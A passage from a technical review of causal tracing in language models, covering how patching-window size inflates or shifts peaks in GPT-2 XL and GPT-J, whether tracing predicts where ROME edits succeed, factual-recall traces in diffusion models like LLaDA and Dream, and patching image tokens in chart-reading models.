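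The example gives a ratio of 1.44 for ten layers, fairly close to the measured 1.59, but it does not fit the ratios for narrow windows. For three equal layers to reach a ratio of 1.40 from the same starting point, each would have to add about 0.43 to the log odds. Each layer would then gain 4 points alone, and the three together would gain 17. Those gains are hard to reconcile with weak single-layer effects and an original peak of 6.6 points for ten layers. Averages complicate the comparison because prompts that start near zero are on a more curved part of the scale than the average suggests.

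Zhang and Nanda also found an excess when they measured the logit difference, which does not have this curvature. This is more direct evidence that probability is not the whole explanation. They don't report separate ratios for the two measures, so it is unclear how much of the 40% to 75% comes from using probability.

The choice of measure also changed which token looked important. With windows of five layers, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided them by the effects at the subject's middle tokens:

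| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise corruption, patching the last subject token had a larger effect than patching the middle tokens when measured by probability, but a smaller effect when measured by logit difference. The concentration of effect at the last subject token is therefore partly due to using probability as the metric.

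### Illustration 2: two linear layers

The next example has no curvature, but the layers still depend on each other. Suppose the clean and corrupted inputs differ by a signal of size 1, and the answer's score is the size of the signal after two layers. Layer 1 adds $a$ times its input to the signal, and layer 2 adds $b$ times its input. In the clean run, the final signal has size $(1+a)(1+b)$.

Each patch inserts a clean output into the corrupted run, where the signal is 0:

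- Restoring layer 1 adds $a$. Layer 2 responds to this and adds $ab$, for an effect of $a(1+b)$.
- Restoring layer 2 adds its clean output, which it computed from the clean input and the clean output of layer 1. The effect is $b(1+a)$.
- Restoring both adds $a$ and $b(1+a)$, for an effect of $a + b + ab$.

The single effects sum to $a + b + 2ab$, so

$$\text{joint effect} - \text{sum of single effects} = -ab$$

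If both gains are positive, the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the single-patch effects. With $a = b = 0.5$, each single patch has an effect of 0.75, so the sum is 1.5, while the joint effect is 1.25. The term $ab$ is the part of the signal that passes through both layers. Each single patch restores it, so the sum counts it twice. The gap grows with the number of layers. For ten linear layers with a gain of 0.05 each, the joint effect is 0.63 and the sum is 0.78.

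This is a problem for the explanation that the joint patch blocks corrupted information. Patching layer 2 alone replaces its corrupted output just as the joint patch does, so the sum of the single-patch effects already includes that benefit. Blocking can make the joint effect larger than the sum only if the harm done by one layer's corrupted output depends on whether another layer is clean.

A later layer that counteracts an earlier one can create such a dependence even in a linear model. Let $a = 1$ and $b = -0.2$. Restoring layer 1 alone gives 0.8, because layer 2 removes a fifth of the restored signal. Restoring layer 2 alone gives −0.4, because its clean output counteracts a signal that is absent. These effects sum to 0.4, while the joint effect is 0.6, a ratio of 1.5. Without such opposition, the joint effect can exceed the sum only if the model has a nonlinearity. Transformers have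 several, including the activation function inside each MLP, the attention weights, and the normalization before each sublayer.

A threshold fits the explanation from joint computation. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, which requires two inputs, patching either input alone has no effect, so the entire effect of patching both exceeds the sum of the single effects. A threshold cannot account for the entire peak in GPT-2 XL, because the single-layer effects there add up to 57% to 71% of it. However, the peak is an average over prompts, and it could include some prompts with a strong threshold and others where the layers' effects simply add.

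### What an excess says about the layers

The difference between a joint effect and a sum has an exact form. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of patching several components equals the sum of their single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. They prove it for patching corrupted activations into a clean run, but the same algebra applies to restoration. For two components,

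$$E_{AB} = E_A + E_B + I_{AB}$$

where $I_{AB}$ is the interaction. A window of $w$ layers has $2^w - w - 1$ such terms: 4 for three layers, 26 for five and 1,013 for ten. The excess is their net total, in which positive and negative terms can cancel. A ratio of 1.59 shows that interactions exist and that the positive ones prevail, but not which layers interact.

Both signs of interaction in the linear example also occur in GPT-2 small, where Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interactions between attention heads. All 36 pairs in which the later head uses information from the earlier one to help find the answer had a negative interaction, as with two positive gains. All eight pairs in which the later head instead pushes against the right answer had a positive interaction. These results show that both patterns are possible, but they don't show which one dominates in factual recall, because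 they cover attention heads and not MLPs.

Adjacent layers do not always interact, and when they do, their joint effect can be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. *Accordion* (2026), a study of running language models at varying depth, removed layers and measured the increase in the model's loss. For sets of three adjacent layers, the joint increase was smaller than the sum of the separate increases, while for three spaced layers the two were about equal. Results also varied between adjacent pairs. Removing layers 10 and 11 together increased the loss by 0.47 times the sum of their separate increases, compared with 0.97 times for layers 9 and 10.

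Removing and restoring activations can give opposite results for the same mechanism, so these ratios below 1 are consistent with the ratios above 1 in GPT-2 XL. If the answer depends on both of two layers, restoring them together has a larger effect than the sum of restoring each alone. Removing them together has only half the summed effect, because removing either one already does all the damage. In a linear chain with positive gains, the joint effect is below the sum in both directions. Patching the same windows in both directions would therefore help distinguish a mechanism that requires both layers from a chain. Zhang and Nanda only patched clean activations into corrupted runs and suggested the reverse as future work.

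### The centre of a window need not hold the fact

An excess that remains when measured in logit difference is evidence that the layers in a window act jointly. The heatmap shows the effect at the window's central layer, but the excess is not evidence that this layer stores or retrieves the fact.

When layers act jointly, the layer at the centre of a window can even look more important than it is. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an answer returns only if the MLP outputs of layers 13 and 22 are both clean, and that no other layer matters. Of the ten-layer windows that Meng and colleagues used, only the one centred on layer 17 contains both. The heatmap would show a peak one layer wide at layer 17, even though layer 17 contributes nothing. If the two required layers were adjacent, the peak would be nine layers wide, compared with ten for a single important layer. For pairs like these,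 the peak narrows as the layers get further apart.

The summed curve would expose this case, because it would be zero at every layer. An experimenter could then find the two layers by leaving one layer at a time out of the ten-layer patch. Omitting layer 13 or 22 would remove the effect, and omitting any other layer would change nothing.

Experiments on attention outputs suggest that important layers need not be adjacent. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, repeated the traces on GPT-2 XL with windows of one, five and nine layers. Instead of adding noise to the subject's embeddings, they replaced the embeddings with a constant vector trained to maximize the probability recovered by restoration. On held-out prompts, restoring the attention outputs of layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability. The highest figure with noise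 was 20.2%.

With the constant vector, attention layers 30, 32 and 34 also stood out. Each recovered more than 8% alone, much more than the other layers. Patching a five-layer window that covers all three can't show that layers 31 and 33 matter less, so Li and Janson suggest testing selected combinations of layers instead of assuming that neighbours work together.

The constant vector also gave a clearer contrast between layers. For windows centred on attention layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise. Weak single-layer effects may thus partly reflect how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. However, this evidence concerns attention at the end of the prompt rather than MLPs at the subject. The constant was also trained in a way that favours restoration, so some of the larger effects may come from a more favourable corrupted run.

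### Single layers first

Zhang and Nanda advise experimenters to patch single layers first and to use windows only if the single-layer effects seem small. They also advise interpreting the result of patching a window as the joint effect of all its layers.

Patching one layer at a time is sometimes enough to locate an effect, as Zhang and Nanda found when they patched single MLPs in the arithmetic experiments on GPT-J. The need for windows in GPT-2 XL therefore comes from how that model recalls facts or how experimenters corrupt the prompts, not from a general weakness of single-layer patching.

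Meng and colleagues had followed the same order, and their reasoning remains in use. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which includes models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, restored windows of MLP and attention outputs because each layer contributed little. In all four models, it found an early effect at the last subject token, mainly from MLPs. The paper also used a gradient-based method, which pointed to the same token and layers, and confirmed by disabling MLPs that the early-to-middle layers mattered at that token.

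Experimenters who follow the advice will use windows mainly where single-layer effects are small, which is also where a joint effect is hardest to assign to particular layers. Plotting the summed single-layer effects beside the joint ones would show how much of each peak is additive. This needs no further runs of the model, because the experimenter has already patched every layer separately.

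## How window size moves the peak in GPT-J, and whether the peak guides editing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested whether the tracing result for a fact predicts where an edit to that fact will succeed. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs at one token position at a time, normally in windows of five layers, and measured the share of the lost probability this recovered. For each centre layer, they kept the largest effect across token positions, which gave one curve per fact.

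### Wider windows raise the curve and move its peak

Hase and colleagues also traced the facts with windows of 1, 3 and 10 layers, and wider windows produced larger effects. They did not plot the sum of the single-layer effects, so their curves don't show how much of the growth comes from layers acting together.

The peaks also moved, with more facts peaking near layer 1 or layer 28 when the windows were narrower. Hase and colleagues attribute this mainly to clipping, the shortening of windows at the ends of the model. In their example, a ten-layer window at layer 1 restores only layers 1 to 5, while one at layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10. (No single window definition gives both ranges, perhaps because one label counts from 0 and the other from 1.) The window at layer 5 includes all the layers in the clipped windows before it and more, so it usually has a larger effect.

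An invented example shows how far window size can move a peak. Suppose restoring layer 2 alone recovers 20% of the lost probability, restoring any other single layer recovers 1%, and the effects add. Each ten-layer window runs from four layers below its centre to five above, as in the appendix by Meng and colleagues.

| Centre layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1% | 20% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
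| Five layers | 22% | 23% | 24% | 24% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Ten layers | 25% | 26% | 27% | 29% − 1% = 28% | 29% | 29% | 10% |

Layer 2 is the important layer at every window size, but the peak moves to layers 3 and 4 with five-layer windows and to layers 5 and 6 with ten-layer windows. At the top of the model, the peak shifts toward lower layers instead.

This matters for a histogram that Hase and colleagues use to motivate their study. The histogram shows that many facts peak at layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit (layers 4 to 9). The exact positions depend on the five-layer window, but narrower windows move peaks outwards, so they would probably not bring the earliest peaks back into the edited range. Later peaks, such as one at layer 18, may come from a token after the subject, because each curve takes the largest effect at any token.

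### A test for concentrated facts that a single layer would fail

Windows also widen peaks, so if only layer 12 matters, five-layer windows give a plateau from layer 10 to layer 14. This widening affects a check by Hase and colleagues, who considered that tracing might fail to predict edit success because most facts are spread over many layers, so that any edit reaches a layer that holds part of the fact. To test this, they repeated the analysis on facts with concentrated effects, meaning that no more than three layers besides the peak layer had at least half the peak effect. Of the 652 facts, 74 met this criterion, and restricting the analysis to them hardly changed the results.

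The plateau in the example would fail this test, because four layers besides the peak have the full effect. In fact, no curve with its peak between layers 5 and 24 can pass if the effects of single layers add and none is negative. Hase and colleagues do not discuss this; it follows from the definition of the test:

1. Let the curve peak at layer $c$ with height $S$. The peak window covers layers $c-2$ to $c+2$.
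2. The windows centred on $c+1$ and $c-4$ lie side by side and together cover layers $c-6$ to $c+3$, which include the whole peak window.
3. Their effects therefore sum to at least $S$, so at least one of them reaches $S/2$.
4. The same holds for the pairs $c+2$ and $c-3$, $c+3$ and $c-2$, and $c+4$ and $c-1$.

These four pairs share no centre, so at least four layers besides the peak reach half its height. The test allows only three. Taking the largest effect over tokens does not help a curve pass, because it can only raise the values around the peak.

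The 74 facts must therefore have peaks near the ends of the model, layers whose effects do not add, or layers that lower the answer's probability. Some facts can pass because windows are clipped at the ends of the model. If only layer 2 matters, for example, the plateau covers just layers 1 to 4. Others can pass because layers interact. If the answer returns only when layers 10 and 12 are both clean, just three windows contain both. But a fact that depends on one layer in the middle of the model, the clearest case of concentration, fails. The unchanged result for these 74 facts is therefore weak evidence about facts stored in a single layer. Allowing four other layers instead of three would include such facts. Tracing one layer at a time would avoid the plateau, though the effects might then be too small to measure well.

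### How much tracing adds to the choice of layer

To test editing, Hase and colleagues used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, such as moving the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. They repeated the edit at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. The rewrite score measures how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability the edit achieved:

$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(\text{false answer}) - P_{\text{original}}(\text{false answer})}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(\text{false answer})}$$

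They then fitted regressions that predicted the rewrite score from the edited layer, the tracing effect at that layer, or both. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

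The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because it may come almost entirely from failed edits to the last layer, layer 28. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested, so there was little variation among those layers to explain. If they average about 98%, the regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply a score near zero at layer 28. Edits there fail because ROME targets the last subject token, and no attention sublayer remains after layer 28 to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

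This ceiling also limits what tracing could add, but it cannot explain the whole result. Hase and colleagues also scored the edits on paraphrased prompts, where success varied much more. The layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in those scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. When they averaged the scores for the original prompt, for paraphrases and for leaving similar subjects unchanged, edits to facts with larger tracing effects scored somewhat worse at most layers.

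They also tried other methods and goals, including edits that changed five layers at once and so matched the tracing window exactly:

| Goal of the edit | Method | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | ROME, one layer | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert a false fact | MEMIT, five layers | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| Insert a false fact | Fine-tuning, five layers | 77.5% | 77.7% |
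| Erase the true fact | ROME, one layer | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Restore the true answer despite noise | ROME, one layer | 42.2% | 42.5% |
| Restore the true answer despite noise | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Tracing helped most in the last row, but it added only 3.2 points there, even though that edit uses the same input as causal tracing and is also meant to raise the right answer's probability.

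The results were nearly identical with ten-layer windows, and similar in GPT-2 XL. Clipping probably isn't the cause, because it raises or lowers the tracing effects of all facts at a given layer, and the regression already accounts for differences between layers. Hase and colleagues did not report regressions for single-layer tracing, so it remains unclear whether that would predict edits better.

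### Where a fact is read and where an edit can overwrite it

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing address different questions, and they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing measures which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing depends on where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Changing a layer's weights can alter the answer even if that layer played no part in recalling the original fact.

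This is possible because each layer adds its output to the residual state. Suppose the MLPs of layers 10 to 14 together add 3 to the logit of "Paris", and layer 5 contributes nothing to it. Tracing would correctly identify layers 10 to 14, but an edit that makes layer 5 write a vector that eventually adds 8 to the logit of "Rome" would still change the answer.

Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They note that this is hard to reconcile with earlier work, which found that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters the residual state.

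*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a more detailed explanation. ROME changes an MLP's output matrix $W$ by adding a product of two vectors:

$$W' = W + ab^{\top}$$

For an input $x$, the edit changes the layer's output by $(b^{\top}x)\,a$, where $b$ responds to the subject and $a$ pushes the model towards the new answer. Neither vector requires $W$ to have stored the old answer. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the study found that intervening along a single direction in the MLP's activations closely approximated ROME's edits. It argues that such directions probably exist in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual state, even if the MLP itself is irrelevant to the task. If so, a successful ROME edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

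Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. From the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B, they selected 16 whose activations best separated true from false answers. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they optimized the edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer. Five of the 24 heads they tried singly were just as effective. The experiment tested a broad behaviour rather than a stored fact and did not use causal tracing, but it shows that a weak editing method can make a location look more important than it is.

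### Later tests of tracing as a guide

Causal tracing remains a common way to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, traces 100 prompts in each model and edits the run of adjacent layers with the largest summed effect. Whether this makes sense depends on whether the layers are chosen for each fact or for a whole model. Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether differences between facts predict edit success at a given layer, so a curve averaged over many facts could still point to a good layer for most of them.

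Choosing a layer for each fact looks unpromising. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. These are only examples, but they pose a problem for ROME, which has to edit a single layer for all wordings.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that there is usually little to gain from choosing separately for each fact. They edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. On CounterFact, the single layer in GPT-2 XL achieved a rewrite accuracy of 98.7%, against 100% for separate choices. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, and there causal tracing also chose poorly:

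| How the layer was chosen, GPT-2 XL on WikiBio | Rewrite accuracy |
|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 68.9% |
| Gradient method of Datta and colleagues | 74.8% |
| Best single layer, found by trying them all | 82.6% |
| Best layer for each fact, found by trying them all | 89.0% |

The gradient method compares how each layer's weights would have to change for the old answer and for the new one, so it uses information about the intended edit that tracing doesn't use. Across datasets and editing methods in GPT-2 XL, its average advantage over tracing in overall score was only about 2%. Datta and colleagues also found that tracing did better than choosing layers at random, so tracing provides some information about where to edit.

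How well the tracing peak guides editing seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared ten-layer tracing windows with edits to every run of four adjacent layers. When the window sizes were matched, the rank correlation between tracing effect and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effect had fallen. Both correlations are between average curves, so the 0.98 does not contradict the weak relationship that Hase and colleagues found across individual facts. Neighbouring windows also overlap, so there are fewer independent comparisons than windows. The study chose its editing layers by measuring edit success directly.

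Results from models that handle other kinds of input are mixed. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. For audio, however, tracing selected layers 27 to 29 for both the first and last words of the subject, so that comparison supports tracing as a guide to position but not to depth. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers of Gemma3. The basic success rate was 95.2% with tracing and 94.8% without. With tracing, one measure of generalization rose from 70.9 to 75.0, but a measure of how well the edit preserved other knowledge fell from 19.8 to 17.4.

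Location may matter more when the aim is to erase a fact. An edit that overrides an answer can leave the original information in the weights, where another prompt or further training may recover it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argued for this reason that edits should target the MLPs that look up a fact instead of the components that tracing identifies by their effect on the output. Hase and colleagues included erasure, but they scored it by the model's outputs and did not try to recover the facts.

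Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, made the storage location known by training invented personal details into randomly chosen weights of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They then applied methods for removing the details and scored each method by the probability that a weight holding them changed more, or in a more telling way, than a weight that did not. Chance is 0.5, and in the 1-billion-parameter model the best existing method reached 0.515 for email addresses. A method given the right weights reached 0.915, and fewer email addresses resurfaced after further training. For phone and driver's license numbers, the best existing method resisted recovery equally well.

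Boglioni and colleagues did not run causal tracing, and their storage sites are weights scattered across layers, so their experiment does not show whether one could find those weights from a tracing peak. The method with access to the right weights also used a different training objective from the others, which may explain part of its advantage.

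## A second peak created by the window in a diffusion language model

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced factual recall in LLaDA-8B, a model that does not write from left to right. They found two peaks when they patched ten-layer windows. After patching other units, they concluded that the early peak marks where the model looks up a fact and that the late one is an artefact of the window.

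### Tracing facts by masking the subject

A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, whereas GPT-2 and similar models predict each token from the tokens to its left. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA-8B, a 32-layer transformer. In training, a random share of the tokens in each text was replaced with a mask token, and the model predicted all the hidden tokens at once. To answer a prompt, it starts with a row of masks, predicts every token, keeps some predictions (usually the most confident), masks the others again and repeats. Its attention runs in both directions, so the states at a subject's name can include information from the words that follow it, which is impossible in GPT-2.

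Guo and colleagues corrupted the prompt with masks instead of the noise that Meng and colleagues used. For each fact from CounterFact, they masked only the answer in the clean run and both the subject and the answer in the corrupted run. They restored clean activations at the subject's tokens and measured the probability of the answer. They report each indirect effect as a share of the total effect, so 1 means full recovery. The model was trained on masked text, so masking should avoid the unnatural internal states that Zhang and Nanda suspect noise causes.

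### A late peak made of small effects

With windows of ten layers, almost a third of the model, nearly all of the effect was at the subject tokens. The effect peaked at layers 0 to 8 and again at layers 18 to 25, and MLPs accounted for most of both peaks. Guo and colleagues then measured each layer in the peaks separately. The attention output of layer 0 had an effect of about 0.23, but no single MLP in either peak exceeded about 0.03. They concluded that the window had produced the late peak by adding up many small contributions.

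Their other figures are compatible with this. On 550 facts, restoring the MLP outputs of layers 18 to 25 together had an effect of 0.207, which is about what eight MLPs with an effect of 0.026 each would add up to. This doesn't prove that the effects are additive, because 0.03 is only an upper limit on each MLP's effect. If the late MLPs averaged 0.01, their sum would be 0.08, and more than half of the 0.207 would be a joint effect.

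Stacking explains the height of the late peak better than its position. If every layer contributed equally and the effects added, the windowed curve would be flat except near the ends of the model. The MLPs around layers 18 to 25 must therefore contribute more than their neighbours, either individually or together. The window combines their weak contributions, which makes them look like one strong site.

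Guo and colleagues also call the late contributions redundant, but that description does not fit a restoration experiment. If these layers could replace one another, restoring any one of them would recover most of the joint effect.

### An early block that single layers miss

One at a time, the early MLPs looked as weak as the late ones. Guo and colleagues then restored parts of the early block together:

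| Restored at the subject tokens | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|
| Layer-0 attention | 0.238 |
| Layer-0 MLP | −0.015 |
| MLPs of layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Layer-0 attention and MLPs of layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

The separate effects of MLPs 1 to 8 add up to at most about 0.24, and their joint effect, 0.781, is more than three times that. In GPT-2 XL, the joint peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times the summed one. An experimenter who patched only single layers in LLaDA would have reported layer-0 attention as the one important component and missed a group of MLPs that restores over three times as much.

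The layer-0 MLP may be another component that matters only in combination with others. It did nothing useful alone, but the MLPs of layers 0 to 8 had an effect of 0.917 in the 550-fact experiment, compared with 0.781 for layers 1 to 8 in the table. The two experiments may have used different facts, but their results for the whole early block are close (0.946 and 0.936), so different facts probably don't explain the whole gap.

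Layer-0 attention and the later MLPs combine in the opposite way. Their separate effects add up to 1.019, slightly more than their joint effect of 0.943. This is consistent with part of the attention's effect passing through the MLPs, so that the sum counts it twice. The joint effect is also so close to 1 that it has little room to grow.

Guo and colleagues propose that layer-0 attention brings the wording of the relation, such as "the mother tongue of", into the states at the subject, and that MLPs 1 to 8 use this combination to look up the fact. To test the first step, they let the subject tokens attend to only one kind of token in layer 0. Attending only to the relation preserved 84% of the effect of layer-0 attention, while attending only within the subject preserved 21%.

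The block results are compatible with the second step but do not test it. The saved MLP outputs come from the clean run, so they already reflect clean layer-0 attention. The results also do not show whether the model needs all eight MLPs or only some.

### How far the comparison holds

The figures 0.781 and 0.24 are comparable only if both come from restoration. Guo and colleagues write that they "ablated" single layers, which would normally mean removing each layer's output from a working run. A small effect would then show only that the model can work without that layer, and the sum of such effects could not be compared with the effect of a joint restoration.

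Several details indicate that they did restore the layers. They call the single-layer results indirect effects, which their formula defines by restoration. In an appendix, they repeat the experiment at the answer position with the same protocol and describe it as restoring hidden states. The block test, which is clearly a restoration, gives 0.238 for layer-0 attention, close to the 0.23 from the single-layer experiment. Elsewhere, they use "ablation" loosely, as the heading for a comparison of "restoration policies". So the two figures are very probably comparable, though they may come from different samples of facts.

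Measuring in probability can also inflate joint effects, as in the earlier example of ten equal steps, and this is a more serious limitation. Suppose the answer has a probability of 50% in the clean run and 1% in the corrupted run, and eight MLPs each add 0.52 to the log odds. Each MLP alone would have an effect of 0.014, for a sum of 0.11, while all eight together would have an effect of 0.78. That joint effect matches the measured one without any interaction between layers.

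The result depends on how unlikely the answer is in the corrupted run. If its probability there is 5%, each MLP on its own would need an effect of 0.039, which is above the reported limit of about 0.03.

The late block has the same problem. In the 1% example, eight independent MLPs with a joint effect of 0.207 would have single effects of 0.007 each, so their joint effect would also be more than three times the sum of those effects. The excess over the sum may therefore separate the two blocks less clearly than it seems to. The joint effects do separate them, since both blocks start from the same corrupted run and the early MLPs restore 0.917 of the total effect, compared with 0.207 for the late ones.

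### The late layers as a conduit

When Guo and colleagues restored the subject's whole states instead of MLP outputs, layers 18 to 25 had a larger effect (1.012) than layers 0 to 8 (0.946). But each residual state includes the outputs of all earlier layers, so the 1.012 is not evidence that layers 18 to 25 contributed anything themselves.

To find out whether the two blocks work in parallel or in series, Guo and colleagues restored one block while holding the other at its corrupted values:

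| Whole states restored | Whole states held corrupted | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0 to 8 | None | 0.946 |
| Layers 0 to 8 | Layers 18 to 25 | 0.019 |
| Layers 18 to 25 | None | 1.012 |
| Layers 18 to 25 | Layers 0 to 8 | 1.012 |

They concluded that the blocks work in series, with the early layers retrieving the fact and the late layers acting as a "conduit" that carries it towards the masked answer.

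The last two rows had to match because restoring only layers 18 to 25 leaves the run the same as an ordinary corrupted run through layer 17. The states in layers 0 to 8 therefore already have their corrupted values, and holding them at those values changes nothing.

The drop from 0.946 to 0.019 shows that before layer 18 almost none of the recovered information had left the subject tokens in a form that could restore the answer. Single-state patches on 194 facts are consistent with this. Restoring the subject's state had an effect of 0.7 to 0.9 from about layer 1 to layer 24, and the effect moved to the masked answer only at around layers 25 to 28. However, holding the states of layers 10 to 15 corrupted would presumably have blocked the same path, so the test shows where the information is but not whether the late layers process it or only pass it on.

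The MLP results suggest that the late layers do more than pass information on. Restoring the MLP outputs of layers 0 to 8 had an effect of 0.917, and blocking the late layers reduced this to 0.148. Guo and colleagues do not say which activations they held corrupted in this version of the experiment. If they corrupted only the late MLP outputs, the clean information in the residual states could still travel through those layers. The drop would then mean either that the late MLPs perform a necessary step or that their corrupted outputs interfere with the answer.

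The evidence therefore suggests that layers 18 to 25 are not a second place where the model retrieves the fact. They may still be important, because a layer can be necessary for the answer even if restoring it alone has little effect.

### Two conflicting traces of LLaDA

Two other studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about where LLaDA recalls facts, and much of the difference comes from what they patched. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reported an early MLP site using ten-layer windows. In *TimeROME-DLM*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) restored one layer at a time and found large effects for residual states in layers 8 to 19, but much smaller ones for single MLP and attention outputs. They concluded that the residual stream carries the facts, rather than a single early MLP.

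The block test by Guo and colleagues shows that the two results are compatible. In LLaDA, single MLP outputs have small effects, but many outputs combined, as in a residual state, can have a large effect.

The traces by Yao and colleagues also cover only eight facts, and each patch applies to only one of the eight denoising steps in which the model fills in masked tokens. The subject stays corrupted in the other steps, so a patch can affect later steps only through the tokens the model has already filled in. Choosing a patching unit therefore also means choosing which denoising steps to patch. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), a study of another diffusion language model, lists patching across these steps as an open question.

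*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* divided facts into three groups by the model's confidence. Across these groups, the peak was 17% to 31% of the total effect in LLaDA and 65% to 86% in LLaMA-3-8B, a next-token model of similar size. The study concluded that LLaDA spreads recall over more layers and positions. However, it restored only the last subject token, whereas Guo and colleagues restored the whole subject and recovered over 90%. The number of restored positions is one possible reason for the gap between the two studies' results, but they also used different facts and kinds of corruption.

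That study also checked its tracing results using gradients and disabled MLPs. Both checks agreed closely with tracing, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98, but the study compared all three methods over the same ten-layer windows. Their agreement cannot rule out stacking, because adding up small effects within each window could produce a similar peak in all three curves.

### The replication on Dream-7B

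Guo and colleagues repeated the trace on 432 facts in Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model. The states at the subject had their largest effect around layer 5, the MLP effect was again high in the early layers, and the masked answer position had the largest effect in the last few layers. The replication covers the shape of the curves but not the comparison between single MLPs and the early block, because they report no block test for Dream.

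In Dream, attention at the subject had an effect of about 0.25 at layers 0 to 5 and almost none from layer 6 onward. Guo and colleagues treat this as matching the layer-0 spike in LLaDA. A ten-layer window would produce this pattern if only layer 0 mattered and each window began five layers below its centre, because only windows centred on layers 0 to 5 would include layer 0.

Guo and colleagues do not state a window for the Dream trace, but they probably used one. When they ran the same kind of trace on LLaDA with the answer visible and the subject hidden, they found an MLP effect of about 0.9 at the answer's tokens in layers 0 to 8. No single MLP had an effect close to that in the original direction, which suggests that this reversed trace used a window too.

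The late peak is less clearly replicated in Dream. Guo and colleagues call the subject's curves there bimodal but describe only an early rise. The later peak they describe comes from attention outputs at the relation's tokens in layers 18 to 23, with an effect of about 0.20, whereas the LLaDA peak they attributed to stacking came from MLPs at the subject.

Unlike LLaDA, Dream began training from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a next-token model, and kept the arrangement in which the state at each position predicts the following token (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Dream 7B*). *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found an early attention effect in both Qwen2.5-7B and Dream. Dream may therefore have inherited the effect from Qwen, so its presence in both Dream and LLaDA is weaker evidence that masked training produces it.

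## How many token positions to patch when a model reads a chart

Two of the LLaDA studies restored different numbers of subject tokens, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Charts allow a finer comparison because an image enters a vision-language model as a grid of tokens. An experimenter can change one small part of a chart and then patch the tokens for that part, for the area next to it, or for both, as *Inside VLM Chart Reading* does in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B.

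### Three regions of one bar

The charts are synthetic, each with up to three series of coloured bars over four to six categories. The series and categories have made-up names. The prompt asks for the exact value of one bar. To answer, a model has to match the series to its colour in the legend, find the category under the horizontal axis, locate the top of the bar and read its height off the vertical scale.

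For the main comparison, the study made a second version of each chart in which the target bar is one axis tick taller or shorter, say 25 instead of 20. The clean run receives the original chart and the corrupted run receives the edited one. The study then restored clean states at the image tokens of one of three regions:

- **The whole bar:** everything the bar covers in either version, or 2.1% of the image for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.5% for InternVL3.5.
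- **The changed part:** the strip at the top that the bar covers in only one version, or 0.6% and 0.7%.
- **The unchanged part:** the rest of the bar, or 1.5% and 1.8%.

The study tests all three regions on the same 500 chart pairs, and both models read every chart in these pairs correctly. Restoration is the share of the total effect that patching recovers, as with the normalized logit difference. The study measures it with the log-probability of the complete answer because a number can take more than one token.

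In the first experiment, the study patched the image tokens as they entered the language model. For Qwen2.5-VL, it also tried expanding each selected token to a 3 × 3 block of tokens.

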